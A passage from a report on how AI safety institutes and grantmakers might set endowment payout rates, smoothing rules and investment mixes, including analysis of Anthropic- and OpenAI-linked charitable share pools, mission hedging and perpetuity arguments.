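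It is therefore reasonable to plan for research costs rising two percentage points a year faster than consumer prices, though the university data alone would not justify that assumption. In the earlier example, a private foundation's legal minimum payout came to 4.84% of investments. That is just within the 4.9% spending limit if research costs follow consumer prices, but far above the 2.9% limit if they rise two points faster. In the second case, a foundation paying only the minimum could expect to fund a little over half as much research after 30 years as at the start. A public charity could keep its spending to 2.9%.

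### Campbell and Martin's stricter test

The median is a rather crude standard for a fund that has to last. It depends only on whether each outcome falls in the upper or lower half, so losing 90% of the fund counts no more than losing 10%. Campbell and Martin, in *Sustainability in a Risky World*, give severe losses more weight by requiring that expected welfare not decline over time.

Their model is about a whole society, but it also applies to an institute if "welfare" means the value of its work. Each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, and *risk aversion*, γ, measures how quickly that added value falls. When γ is 1, halving the budget does as much harm as doubling it does good. When γ is 2, the harm from halving is twice the good from doubling.

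Campbell and Martin prove that the highest sustainable payout equals the *certainty-equivalent return*, the guaranteed return that would be worth as much to the spender as the risky investments they actually hold. If markets fluctuate without sudden crashes, this is

s = m − γv²/2.

The simple formula is the case where γ is 1. With the same 6% return and 15% volatility, a γ of 2 lowers the limit from 4.9% to 3.75%, and a γ of 3 lowers it to 2.6%. If costs grew two percentage points faster, those two limits would fall to 1.75% and 0.6%.

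When the spender has also chosen the best mix of safe and risky assets for their γ, the limit is exactly halfway between the safe interest rate and the portfolio's expected return. In one of Campbell and Martin's examples, the safe rate is 4.5%, the expected return is 9%, the volatility is 15% and γ is 2, so the limit is 6.75%. Under the median test, it would be 7.9%. Campbell and Martin then add a 2% chance each year of a disaster that destroys half the value of the risky asset. A spender who can move some money into safe assets would now keep about 70% in the risky one, and could spend 6.2%. If no safe asset is available, the limit is 5.75%.

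Under this test, a fund has to do more than keep its real value. In the example without disasters, the average fund has to grow by 2.25% a year. Risk accumulates, so later generations face a wider range of outcomes and need more money on average to be as well off as earlier ones.

Unlike a rule tied to the expected return, the test also does not affect investment choices. Under such a rule, trustees can raise this year's budget by buying riskier assets with higher expected returns, while most of the cost falls on their successors. Campbell and Sigalov show that this temptation grows when safe interest rates fall. It persists even if the rule uses the compound return. In the example in Campbell's slides, trustees under a compound-return rule hold 62% of the fund in risky assets when the safe real rate is about 2%, and 76% when it is about −0.9%. Without the rule, they would hold 62% in both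 cases.

An AI safety institute should probably use a γ well above 1. If it lost half its budget, it would have to dismiss people who had taken years to learn to work together, and rebuilding the team would cost more than keeping it. A grantmaker that supplies a small part of the field's money can use a lower γ, because other funders may step in when its own fund falls, at least if they hold different investments. For an institute with no other income, the 3.75% limit seems a better starting point than 4.9%.

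### The chance of a large loss

Even a payout below the limit leaves a real chance of a bad result. The table below shows calculations for a $100 million fund with an average real return of 6% and a volatility of 15%. They assume that the institute spends a fixed percentage of the fund each year and receives no gifts, that each year's return is independent of the others, and that returns follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A large loss means the fund is worth less than half its original value after inflation.

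| Payout rate | Median value after 30 years | Large loss after 10 years | Large loss after 30 years | Large loss at some point within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $176M | 3% | 6% | 20% |
| 5% | $96M | 8% | 21% | 41% |
| 7% | $53M | 16% | 47% | 67% |

Over ten years, the payout rate doesn't matter very much because market luck has a larger effect. Over 30 years, the difference between paying out 3% and 7% is very large. The last column may matter most to a director, because a recovery in year 25 does little to help an institute that had to halve its budget in year 12.

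Readers can account for research costs that rise faster than inflation by adding the extra growth to the payout rate before using the table. If costs outpace inflation by two percentage points a year, the 7% row applies to a 5% payout. In that case, there is a 47% chance that after 30 years the institute can afford less than half the research it could at the start.

The table also assumes that the institute cuts its spending as soon as the fund falls. Mork and colleagues point out that a 20% drop in asset prices would mean a 20% cut in spending, which few organisations with permanent staff would find easy. An institute that kept its budget steady would spend a larger share of the fund after each fall, leaving less invested when prices recovered.

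Thomas (2025), in *A 4% withdrawal rate for retirement spending*, studied that case for retirees whose spending rises at a fixed rate whatever markets do. In Thomas's approximation, variance (the square of volatility) reduces the sustainable rate in the same way as spending growth, with the full variance counted instead of half. With a 6% return and 15% volatility, the formula gives a first-year payout of 3.5% for a budget that has to last forever, or 1.6% if costs outpace inflation by two percentage points. A fund that only had to last 30 years could start at about 4.2% even with the faster cost growth. These rates are not especially cautious, since the odds of success were roughly even when Thomas tested the approach on historical 30-year retirements.

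All these calculations treat the average return as known, and Campbell and Martin acknowledge that their model does too. With a volatility of 15%, an average estimated from 30 years of data has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so a fund that has averaged 6% could easily have a true average of 4%. In that case the simple limit would be 2.9% before any allowance for research costs, and an institute paying out 3% would face the risks in the 5% row.

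## Rules that set each year's spending

If an institute spends a fixed percentage of its endowment each year, its budget falls as sharply as the endowment does, so many boards adopt a rule that spreads the cut over several years. The slower cut protects current staff, but it uses up capital and leaves the institute less to spend later.

Suppose an institute's fund held $100 million at the start of each of the past two years. Last year its investments lost 25% and it paid out $5 million at the end of the year, so it now has $70 million. There has been no inflation.

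### Rules for a fund meant to last

The simplest rule is a fixed share of the fund's current value. With a payout rate of 5%, the institute can now spend

5% × $70 million = $3.5 million,

so this year's staff bear the whole shock at once. The fund cannot run out, because the institute only ever takes a twentieth of what is left. But Forsyth, Vetzal and Westmacott (2021), in *Optimal control of the decumulation of a retirement portfolio with variable spending*, point out that a retiree who follows this rule may end up with too little to live on. An institute could likewise find itself with too little to keep a working research team.

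The Ford Foundation introduced a gentler version in 1969, according to Sequoia Financial (2025). It applied its payout rate to the fund's average value over three years. For the institute, this gives

5% × ($100 million + $100 million + $70 million) ÷ 3 = $4.5 million.

The budget falls by 10% this year, and more cuts follow as the two older values drop out of the average. The average also lags behind inflation. If prices and the fund both grow by 3% a year, 5% of the three-year average is about 4.9% of the current value.

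Most American universities use a moving average of this kind. AGB, an association of university governing boards, cites a 2021 survey in which 74% of institutions did.

A board that wants to protect its staff completely can ignore the fund's value and raise last year's spending by inflation. With no inflation, the institute spends $5 million again, which is now 7.1% of the fund, and the whole loss reduces what the fund can support later. The investment firm Elm Wealth (2021) modelled a fund that starts at $100, has an expected real return of 5.1% and pays out an inflation-adjusted $5.10 a year, whatever markets do. The fund had roughly a 50% chance of running out within about 35 years.

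Yale and some other universities combine the two approaches. Their payout is a weighted average of last year's spending, usually adjusted for inflation, and the target share of the fund's current value. With weights of 80% and 20%, the institute spends

80% × $5 million + 20% × 5% × $70 million = $4.7 million.

Mork and colleagues call this the MIT-Tobin rule and report that the weight on last year's spending is often as high as 80%. With a weight of zero, a board would spend a fixed share of the endowment each year, and with a weight of 100%, spending would just follow inflation.

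The rules differ more over a longer period. The table shows the results if the investments earned 5% after inflation every later year, with no rebound to make up for the loss.

| Rule | First payout after the loss | Tenth payout | Fund after ten payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of current value | $3.5M | $3.5M | $70.0M |
| Share of a three-year average | $4.5M | $3.4M | $68.4M |
| Weighted rule (80/20) | $4.7M | $3.5M | $63.8M |
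| Last year's spending plus inflation | $5.0M | $5.0M | $51.1M |

Compared with a fixed share, the three-year average lets the institute spend about $1.5 million more over the first two years, but about $80,000 less every year after that. The weighted rule lets it spend about $4.4 million more over the first nine years, but less from the tenth year on, and its budget eventually settles at about $3.1 million. If spending only follows inflation, the budget keeps its purchasing power for 24 years, and the fund runs out in the 25th.

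For an institute that mainly pays researchers, the three-year average seems a good compromise. It gives managers about two years to shrink the team, partly by not replacing people who leave, and the lasting cost is small. A grantmaker can more easily manage with spending a fixed share each year, as long as it has not promised most of its money years ahead.

Private foundations have less choice about how much to spend after good years. If the fund had risen to $130 million, the weighted rule would set a payout of $5.3 million. But a foundation whose investments averaged $130 million over a year would have to pay out about $6.3 million under the 5% rule. It would have to spend the difference or use credit from earlier years when it paid out more than the minimum.

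### An annuity for a fund with an end date

A fund that plans to close can divide its capital into equal yearly payments, as an annuity does. The formula is

payout = fund × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ),

where *r* is the assumed real return and *n* is the number of payments left. With $100 million, a 5% return and ten payments, the institute would start at about $12.95 million a year.

If it kept paying that amount after a bad year, it would run out of money before the last few payments, so it recalculates the payment every year from the money and time it has left. After a 25% loss and the first payment, it would have about $62 million for nine more payments. The next one would be about $8.7 million, a cut of a third, which is slightly more than the cut under a fixed share. The fund makes no payments after those nine, so it spreads the loss equally across them.

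The payout rate rises as the end approaches, from 13% of the fund in the first year to 23% when five payments are left and 100% at the last payment.

Forsyth and colleagues trace this rule to a 2015 proposal by Waring and Siegel for people living on their savings. They also cite Pfau's simulations, which compared several rules for retirees with half their money in shares. The simulations required a 90% chance that some money would be left after 30 years. Retirees whose spending rose only with inflation could start at 2.86% of their savings, while those who recalculated an annuity each year could start at 4.34%. A $100 million fund using the annuity rule could spend about $1.5 million more in the first year, but it would have to accept cuts when markets fall.

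Forsyth and colleagues add a minimum and a maximum withdrawal to the rule. An institute might want a minimum too, so that it can always cover its rent and most important staff, but the money could then run out before the end date.

The board also has to decide which return to assume. Using the full expected return ignores the risk that markets will do worse. *The Optimal Spending Rate versus the Expected Real Return* (2021) calculates the best payout for an owner who dislikes risk. For a fund with an end date, the best payout is again an annuity, but *r* is now the share that the same owner should spend each year from a perpetual fund. In the paper's example, that share is 2.6%, while the expected real return is 6.5%. With ten years to go, the owner should start by spending about 11.4% of the fund a year, compared with about 13.6% if *r* were the expected return.

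If the end date depends on an uncertain event, such as the arrival of much more capable AI, the board will also have to revise *n* as its forecasts change.

### How smoothing can exhaust a fund

Because smoothing delays cuts, the payout in the example rises from 5% of the fund to 6.4% under the three-year average and 6.7% under the weighted rule. A gain lowers the percentage, but by less. If the fund had risen to $130 million, the payout under the weighted rule would have been 4.1%. The average of 6.7% and 4.1% is 5.4%, so the institute can spend more than its 5% target on average without its board deciding to.

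The economists Philip Dybvig and Zhenjiang Qin examine such errors in *How to Squander Your Endowment*. In a short summary, Dybvig explains that endowment managers usually use a flawed test to judge whether they are preserving capital, that common smoothing rules have a similar problem, and that the paper shows how to correct both. The deduction for volatility described earlier corrects the test. A board that smooths its payouts should probably set its target somewhat below the resulting limit, because its average payout rate will tend to be above the target.

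With smoothing, a fund can also run out of money. Under the weighted rule, the payout can fall by at most 20% a year, so a fund that keeps losing value faster than that will eventually be empty. If markets fell by 25% four years in a row, the institute would have $20 million left and its next payout would be $3.2 million, or 16% of the fund. *Institutional spending policies* (2018) also finds that many of the smoothing rules institutions use can deplete a fund.

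Such a long run of losses is very unlikely. *Capital Preservation and Current Spending with Sovereign Wealth Funds and Endowment Funds* (2022) simulates the future of Norway's oil fund and finds that smoothing only modestly raises the risk of depletion after large losses. The more common danger is the gradual decline shown in the table, where the fund settles at a lower level after each shock.

A board can prevent complete depletion by capping the payout at a share of the fund's current value. With a cap of 6%, the institute would spend $4.2 million after the loss instead of $4.7 million. The cap gives staff less protection in the worst years but has no effect in ordinary years.

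Dybvig has also studied a stricter approach, in which spending never falls. The fund has to hold enough safe assets to pay for its current level of spending indefinitely, and can take risks only with the rest. Mork and colleagues show that if safe assets earned 2.5% after inflation, Norway's government would have to move its entire oil fund into them to guarantee withdrawals at their 2022 level. At the same rate, an institute with $100 million could guarantee only $2.5 million a year.

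The level of spending may matter much more than how smooth it is. Mork and colleagues modelled an owner who is especially pained when spending falls below an expected level that rises over time. With 29% of the fund in shares, a constant payout rate of 2.1% was almost as good for the owner as the best possible plan. A rate of 3.3% with the same investments was as bad as losing 21% of the fund at the start, and smoothing the payouts did not change the 21% figure.

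### Whether universities keep to their rules

American universities still pay out about 5% of their endowments a year. Cambridge Associates reported an average of 5.1% for fiscal 2025, close to the 5.2% that doctoral universities averaged between 1993 and 2009, although the two samples differ. But many universities seem to have departed from their own spending rules in bad years.

The main evidence comes from Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010). *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* covers just over 200 American doctoral universities from 1986 to 2009, a period that included the technology crash and the global financial crisis. The version published in 2014 reports the same main result.

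They measured a financial shock as the endowment's gain or loss in dollars, divided by the university's yearly costs. If a university with yearly costs of $1 billion lost 20% of its $500 million endowment, the shock would be −10%. They then compared universities of the same type, public or private, in the same state and year, such as UCLA and Berkeley. A recession or a cut in state funding would affect both, so it could not easily explain a difference between them.

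Most of the universities based their payouts on past values of the endowment, so a year's return should not have affected that year's payout. Gains had little effect, but universities cut their payouts straight away after losses. A 10% investment loss was associated with a payout about 8% lower that year, or 11% lower in the closest comparisons.

Brown and colleagues knew the exact payout rule for 69 endowments. At these, an endowment loss equal to 10% of the university's budget lowered the payout rate by about half a percentage point relative to the rule. The rate could still rise because the endowment had shrunk, but by less than the rule allowed.

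The old legal floor, which stopped charities from spending a fund below the total of its original gifts, does not seem to explain the cuts, because the result hardly changed when Brown and colleagues adjusted for it. They think it more likely that university leaders hoard, caring about the size of the endowment for its own sake. They found that the cuts came almost entirely from universities whose endowment was within 10% of its value when the current president took office. A president in that position may not want to be remembered for shrinking the endowment. But only 12% of the observations fall in this range, so the evidence for the motive is weaker than the evidence for the cuts.

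Staff numbers fell as well. After a loss worth 10% of its budget, a university had 2.9% fewer tenured and tenure-track academics than similar universities in the same year, and the number fell by a further 6.1% the next year. Support staff fell by 6.5% and maintenance staff by 4.3% in the first year, while the number of administrators did not change significantly. Gains did not lead universities to hire more academics.

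These effects are surprisingly large, because at a 5% payout rate, losing capital worth 10% of a year's budget reduces annual income by only about 0.5% of the budget. Lost payouts alone can hardly explain such cuts, so the universities may also have expected gifts or other income to fall. Endowment payouts covered only about 5% of costs at the average university in the sample. An AI safety institute funded entirely by its endowment would have no tuition fees or government grants to help offset a cut in payouts.

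Rosen and Sappington (2016), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, studied more than 700 universities between 1987 and 2009 and found that payouts responded about equally to endowment gains and losses. Their sample is much broader, so the sharper reaction to losses found elsewhere may be specific to large research universities. Boards should expect pressure to cut more than their spending rule requires, but they should not assume that every endowed institution will do so.

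Some economists would want universities to spend more in bad years. Fischer Black and Robert Merton saw an endowment as insurance against a fall in an institution's other income. On this view, an institute that loses a major grant should temporarily withdraw more from its fund. None of the five rules does this, because their formulas do not include other income. Brown and colleagues found no consistent evidence that universities used their endowments this way when government funding fell. For AI safety groups, whose grants come from a few large donors, such insurance could be one of the main reasons to have an endowment.

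Boards can also change the rule. In *The Interaction of Spending Policies, Asset Allocation Strategies*, Brown and Tiu found that about a quarter of endowments changed their spending policy each year and that half did so at least once. Institutions that could make special temporary withdrawals were less likely to change their permanent rule. An AI safety institute could therefore decide in advance who may approve an extra withdrawal if it loses a grant, and how soon spending must return to the formula.

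## Endowments held in AI company shares

Spending rules can spread a loss over several years, but they do little for a fund whose whole value depends on one share price. The largest pools of charitable money from the AI industry are in that position. Most consist of shares in Anthropic, and the biggest is a stake in OpenAI. Together they could fund today's philanthropic AI safety work many times over, but very little of the money is promised to it.

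### The Anthropic pools

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund that would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, citing the final prospectus, reports that Anthropic has since transferred about 846.8 million shares to the fund, worth $70.3 billion at the offer price of $83 (*米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出*, 2026).

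The board may add up to 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises by half, first at $124.50 and then at $186.75. The price must close above the threshold on at least 90 of the latest 120 trading days, and its average over the last ten must also be above it, so the fund cannot receive more shares before the spring of 2027. With the added shares, a 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund, to about $148 billion.

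The fund is an LLC that Anthropic wholly owns, so it has no minimum payout, and Anthropic has published no timetable for spending. Anthropic's board decides on payouts until it approves separate rules for the fund. Four managers then take over: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, their co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors.

None of this money is earmarked for AI safety. Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company because the research also has commercial value. As an example of what the fund might support, it mentions help for workers displaced by AI. It also rules out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes part of AI policy work. An accounting professor quoted by Pollard and Grantham-Philips called the plan a commitment to "yet-to-be-specified wider goals".

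The seven co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares are larger but much less firm. Anthropic's stock market filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no fixed dates, amounts or recipients (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The co-founders also cannot sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing. In October the pledges were worth almost $80 billion at the latest private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A month later the same pledges were worth $112 billion at the offer price.

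Employees' gifts will probably reach charities first. About half of the staff take part in a matching programme, in which Anthropic adds three shares for each one given by longer-serving employees and one for each given by newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with a further $53 billion at $95 a share. Much of this may go to donor-advised funds and stay there for years. Each donor chooses the causes, and some will surely choose AI safety, but an institute can't budget for this money yet.

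### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the New York Times, reports that the foundation valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025 in its first tax filing since the company's restructuring. The holdings were $140.2 billion of equity (about 26% of the company) and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. It is not a private foundation, so it has no legal minimum payout.

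In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its term for technical work that reduces AI's risks and helps society adapt. Newsday noted in March 2026 that the foundation had set no time frame. That month OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly as early spending towards the $25 billion.

The foundation seems to have kept to that pace. In early December 2026, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. But $1 billion is only 0.6% of the foundation's assets, and a 5% payout would be more than $8 billion a year. At $1 billion a year, the foundation would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion, even if all its grants counted toward that total.

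AI resilience is the only part of this that overlaps much with AI safety, and the foundation has not said how much of the $25 billion will go to it. Most of the grants it has described in detail are for other things. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for open health datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists $50 million for 163 community nonprofits. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation board in September, which is an encouraging sign for safety groups.

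| Pool | Approximate value | What is binding | Promised to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70B at the offer price | Anthropic has transferred the shares but need not pay anything out | Nothing |
| Later additions to that fund | Up to 2% of Anthropic per step | Nothing; the board decides each time | Nothing |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledges | $112B at the offer price | Nothing | Nothing specific |
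| Anthropic employees' gifts and match | $76B at $95 a share | Gifts, once a charity has received them | Whatever each donor chooses |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167B at the end of 2025 | It must use its assets for its charitable mission, at no set pace | An unstated part of $25B |

### What concentration does to spending

A single company's shares are far more volatile than a diversified portfolio, which sharply lowers the amount a fund can spend. Suppose a share is equally likely to gain 70% or lose 50% each year after inflation. Its average return is 10%, which is excellent, and its volatility is 60%, which is high but plausible for a young technology company. By the formula given earlier, the highest payout that preserves the typical fund is

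10% − (0.60)²/2 = 10% − 18% = −8%.

No payout rate, even zero, would preserve the median fund's value. One good year and one bad year would turn $100 million into $85 million before the institute spent anything. After ten years, the median fund would be worth about $44 million with no spending and about $23 million with a 5% payout. The *average* fund with no spending would have grown to $259 million.

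At a volatility of 60%, a typical daily move is a little under 4%. Anthropic's shares have moved more sharply than that since they began trading on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50, closed that day at $97.17 and lost 8.5% the next day. They fell to $73.85 the following week, and on 30 November they rose 15.9% to close at $106.45, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

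The Public Benefit Fund's shares were worth $62.5 billion at the low and $90.1 billion at the close on 30 November. The difference is about fifteen times what philanthropists expect to spend on AI safety in all of 2026. A 5% payout based on the fund's current value would have given a yearly budget of $3.1 billion at the low and $4.5 billion at the close. A few weeks of trading after a listing are a poor guide to volatility in later years, particularly when the company has sold only about 6% of its shares. But a fund that plans to spend from such shares soon after a listing has to cope with that early volatility.

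Selling some of the shares helps a great deal. The next table shows mixes of the volatile share and the diversified portfolio used earlier, which has an average real return of 6% and a volatility of 15%. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two and annual rebalancing to the same mix.

| Share of fund in the AI company | Average return | Volatility | Highest payout that preserves the median fund |
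|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | 15% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 17% | 4.9% |
| 25% | 7.0% | 23% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 34% | 2.1% |
| 75% | 9.0% | 47% | None |
| 100% | 10.0% | 60% | None |

By this measure, holding a tenth of the fund in one AI company barely lowers the spending limit, and holding a quarter lowers it by half a percentage point. Larger holdings lower it much more. Under Campbell and Martin's stricter test with a γ of 2, even a quarter cuts the limit from 3.75% to 1.8%.

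A small institute that receives $20 million of listed shares can sell most of them in an afternoon. The Public Benefit Fund holds almost as many shares as Anthropic sold in its offering, so it would have to sell over years. According to 日本時事新聞, the prospectus includes a warning that sales by charities could push the price down. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is not yet listed.

### Merton on costs and other income

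So far this report has treated the fund as the institute's only asset. Robert Merton argued in *Optimal Investment Strategies for University Endowment Funds* (1993) that it is a mistake to invest an endowment without considering the university's other assets, which include fees, grants and future gifts. He advised trustees to decide first what mix of risks they want across all assets, then subtract the risks that the other income already carries. Two universities with the same aims and total wealth may therefore need quite different endowment portfolios.

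An institute might have a $100 million endowment and expect future grants with a present value of another $100 million. If its donors hold half their wealth in AI shares and give in proportion to their wealth, the expected grants carry the same exposure as $50 million of AI shares. If the institute wants a quarter of the combined $200 million exposed to AI companies, the grants already provide that, and the endowment should hold no AI shares.

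Many AI safety groups are in roughly this position. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025. About 70% of the field's expected funding for 2026 comes through Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation. All three are backed at least partly by AI company shares, though much of Coefficient's money comes from elsewhere.

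Merton's other point was that an endowment should protect against rises in the cost of what the institution does. Unlike the first, this point supports holding AI shares, because a safety institute's salaries tend to follow those at AI companies. If salaries make up 70% of a $10 million budget, and a doubling of AI share prices raises researchers' pay by a fifth, costs rise by $1.4 million a year. At a 4.5% payout, covering that increase takes $31 million of extra capital, which is what $31 million of AI shares would have gained by doubling. An institute funded entirely by a $222 million endowment therefore has a reason to keep about 14% of it in AI shares.

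An institute that gets half its budget from donors made rich by AI needs the hedge less, because a 28% rise in their grants would cover the same cost. A crash is the greater risk. If share prices and the donors' grants both halved, the institute would lose $2.5 million a year, and salaries rarely fall fast enough to make up for that. Most of the field probably resembles this second institute more than the first.

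### Mission hedging

*Mission hedging* means holding assets that gain value when a charity's work is most needed. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran introduced the term in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), which argues that a foundation may do more good by investing in companies whose activities it opposes. If oil companies do well because the world is burning more oil, a climate foundation that owns their shares has more money when there is more damage to fight. An AI safety fund could hold AI shares for the same reason.

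The case for holding AI shares depends on whether a dollar does more good under fast AI progress than under slow progress. In a simple example, the two are equally likely. AI shares multiply a fund by 2.5 if progress is fast and by 0.5 if it is slow, while a diversified portfolio multiplies it by 1.5 either way, so the average return is the same. The AI shares do 22% more expected good than the diversified portfolio if a dollar does twice as much good under fast progress as under slow, and 22% less if it does half as much.

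Diminishing returns limit the size of the hedge. Even if a dollar is worth twice as much under fast progress, an institute with a γ of 1 should put only half its money in AI shares, and one with a γ of 2 only about a quarter. If a dollar is worth the same whether progress is fast or slow, neither institute should hold any.

The case for holding AI shares depends on money being more useful in the dangerous futures, and danger alone does not make it more useful. Fast progress raises the stakes and creates urgent problems, but it also leaves less time to hire and train people, and other donors who own AI shares will be richer too. The premise is more likely to hold for a fund that can pay for things quickly, such as computing power for existing teams, than for one that plans to build a new institute.

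The strategy also depends on AI share prices rising with the danger. Over several years they probably do, since more capable systems bring in more revenue, and a binding pause would lower both the danger and the price. But the link is unreliable. Competition could pass most of the gains to customers, or the dangerous system could come from a government or from a company whose shares the fund does not hold. A serious accident might raise estimates of the danger while share prices fell. And a fund that buys after investors have come to expect fast progress gains little when that progress arrives, because the share price already reflects it.

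Trading since November shows how much besides the danger from AI affects share prices. Canelakes describes a day when the Nasdaq index rose about 6% on news that Nvidia was reinstating its chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. The 44% price rise between the late-November low and the close on 30 November did not reflect a matching change in the danger from AI. A broad basket of AI companies, including chipmakers, would track the industry's progress better than any one of them.

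The gains must also arrive while there is still time to spend them, which favors listed shares over founders' shares that nobody may sell until late 2027. A $100 million fund that buys shares in a $1.5 trillion company from other investors has almost no effect on the company's access to capital. The objection that owning AI shares speeds up AI is therefore less serious than the objection that it creates conflicts of interest.

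The premises hold best for donors whose wealth comes from something largely unrelated to AI, such as property or a family manufacturing business. They might reasonably keep 10–25% in a basket of AI shares. An institute that depends on Anthropic or OpenAI money already has a large hedge. It will need its endowment most if those donors fail, so the endowment should hold assets other than AI shares.

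Manifund (2025) proposed a way to move this risk to donors who want it. An Anthropic employee would donate shares, an outside donor would donate the same value in cash, and the two would swap. The employee could then fund a charity immediately, while the outside donor's account would hold the shares for later grants. The swap would protect the employee if Anthropic did badly and leave the outside donor with more to give if it did well. As of April 2025, Anthropic was not very interested. The need for such swaps will shrink as employees become free to sell, but they could also suit holders of unlisted OpenAI shares.

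### AI and interest rates

Bonds are the usual alternative to shares, and expected AI progress affects them too. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that real interest rates should rise if people expect AI either to make the world much richer or to destroy it. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer, or dead, in ten years, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

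In the standard model behind this argument, the safe real rate is approximately

r = ρ + γg + h,

where ρ is impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. With 1% impatience, a γ of 1 and 2% growth, the rate is 3%. If people came to expect 10% growth, it would be 11%. If they instead expected 2% growth and a 5% yearly risk of extinction, it would be 8%. Chow and colleagues support the first link with data from many countries, in which higher expected growth goes with higher real rates. Nobody has comparable evidence for growth of 10%, let alone for extinction.

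The main consequence for an endowment is that long-term bonds are risky to hold while it waits to spend. If the real rate rose from 2% to 4%, an inflation-protected bond that makes a single payment in 30 years would lose 44% of its value. Short-term bonds would lose almost nothing, and the fund could soon reinvest at the higher rate. The effect on shares is unclear, because profits may grow faster but investors would discount them more heavily.

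Higher rates would also reduce the endowment a new institute would need. To spend $10 million a year from safe assets alone, an institute needs $400 million at a real rate of 2.5% and $200 million at 5%. This is welcome if rates rise because of growth, but if they rise because people fear extinction, the higher rate only compensates savers for the chance that there will be no later years to fund.

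A fund could make a mission hedge by betting against long-term bonds, which lose value if expectations of transformative AI push up interest rates. The bet does not depend on which company succeeds, and it pays off whether investors come to expect prosperity or catastrophe, provided they do so early enough for the fund to spend the gain. In a 2023 essay, Chow and colleagues concluded from the low rates of the time that markets were not expecting transformative AI within 30 years. Rates can also rise for other reasons, such as government deficits or heavy borrowing to build data centres, so an increase does not necessarily mean that investors expect transformative AI.

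## Should a fund last for ever?

The earlier formulas show how much a perpetual fund can spend, but a donor first has to decide whether the fund should be perpetual at all. The usual case for perpetuity has three premises:

1. The problem will last, so there will always be useful work to pay for.
2. People who live later matter as much as people alive now.
3. A lasting institution keeps knowledge and skills that a temporary project loses when it closes.

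If these premises are true, trustees should preserve the fund's real value and spend only what it can sustain, as Tobin assumed. Critics have disputed each premise since the eighteenth century.

### Whether the problem will last

The best-known early attack on perpetual funds is Turgot's *Foundation* (1757), an article in Diderot's *Encyclopédie*. Turgot, then a young official who would later run France's finances, defined a foundation as any fund set up to serve a purpose in perpetuity. He argued that society's needs change while the founder's instructions stay the same. Leper hospitals still covered Europe, though leprosy had almost disappeared. He thought such bodies survive because some people profit from them, governments are slow to dismantle old institutions, and people are slow to notice that they have become useless.

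Founders may also misjudge the problem from the start. Turgot's example was homes for "repentant women", which admitted only women who could prove a debauched past and did nothing about its causes. An AI safety donor runs a similar risk by endowing a single research method, because developers may be building quite different systems in ten years.

These objections count more against narrow instructions than against perpetual funds, since a donor can name a broad problem and let the trustees choose the methods. But a perpetual fund makes sense only if the problem will last and others will keep neglecting it. Someone will probably have to test and control AI systems for as long as people keep building more capable ones, but philanthropists may not always have to pay for it. Airlines and governments pay for most aviation safety, and AI companies and governments may one day do the same for AI.

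### Whether later people need the money

Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, rejects fairness between generations as a reason to build an endowment. When a university saves a dollar, its current students get less so that later students can have more. If the economy keeps growing, the later students will be richer, so saving transfers money from a poorer group to a richer one. Fairness would then favour borrowing now and having later students repay the debt through higher fees.

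Saving could still do more good in total, because invested money may grow faster than incomes. Hansmann put the real return on university endowments at about 4% a year over the previous sixty years, and growth in US output per person at about 2%. At those rates, after 30 years a dollar grows to $3.24 and people are 1.81 times as rich. The result depends on γ, the measure used earlier of how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, the saved dollar does about 1.8 times as much good as a dollar spent today. If γ is 2, they do almost the same amount of good, and if γ is 3, the saved dollar does only about half as much. In general, saving does more good when the real return is higher than γ times the growth rate.

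Hansmann adds several reasons to save less than this comparison suggests. The university may decline, or better ways of teaching may replace it. Future donors will probably give too, so it should plan on their gifts. Research and teaching are also investments in the future, so a university that adds a dollar to its endowment is betting that shares and bonds will yield more than spending the dollar on research or teaching would.

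He also argues that rising costs are a reason to spend sooner. The deduction for research costs described earlier lets a fund keep the same amount of work going for ever. But if researchers' pay rises two points a year faster than prices, each researcher will cost twice as much after inflation in 35 years, and a fund may do better to hire more of them now.

The point about wealth is weaker for AI safety than for teaching. A student gets much of the benefit of a degree and can pay for it, while safety research also protects people who pay nothing. A rich generation may therefore still spend too little on safety research.

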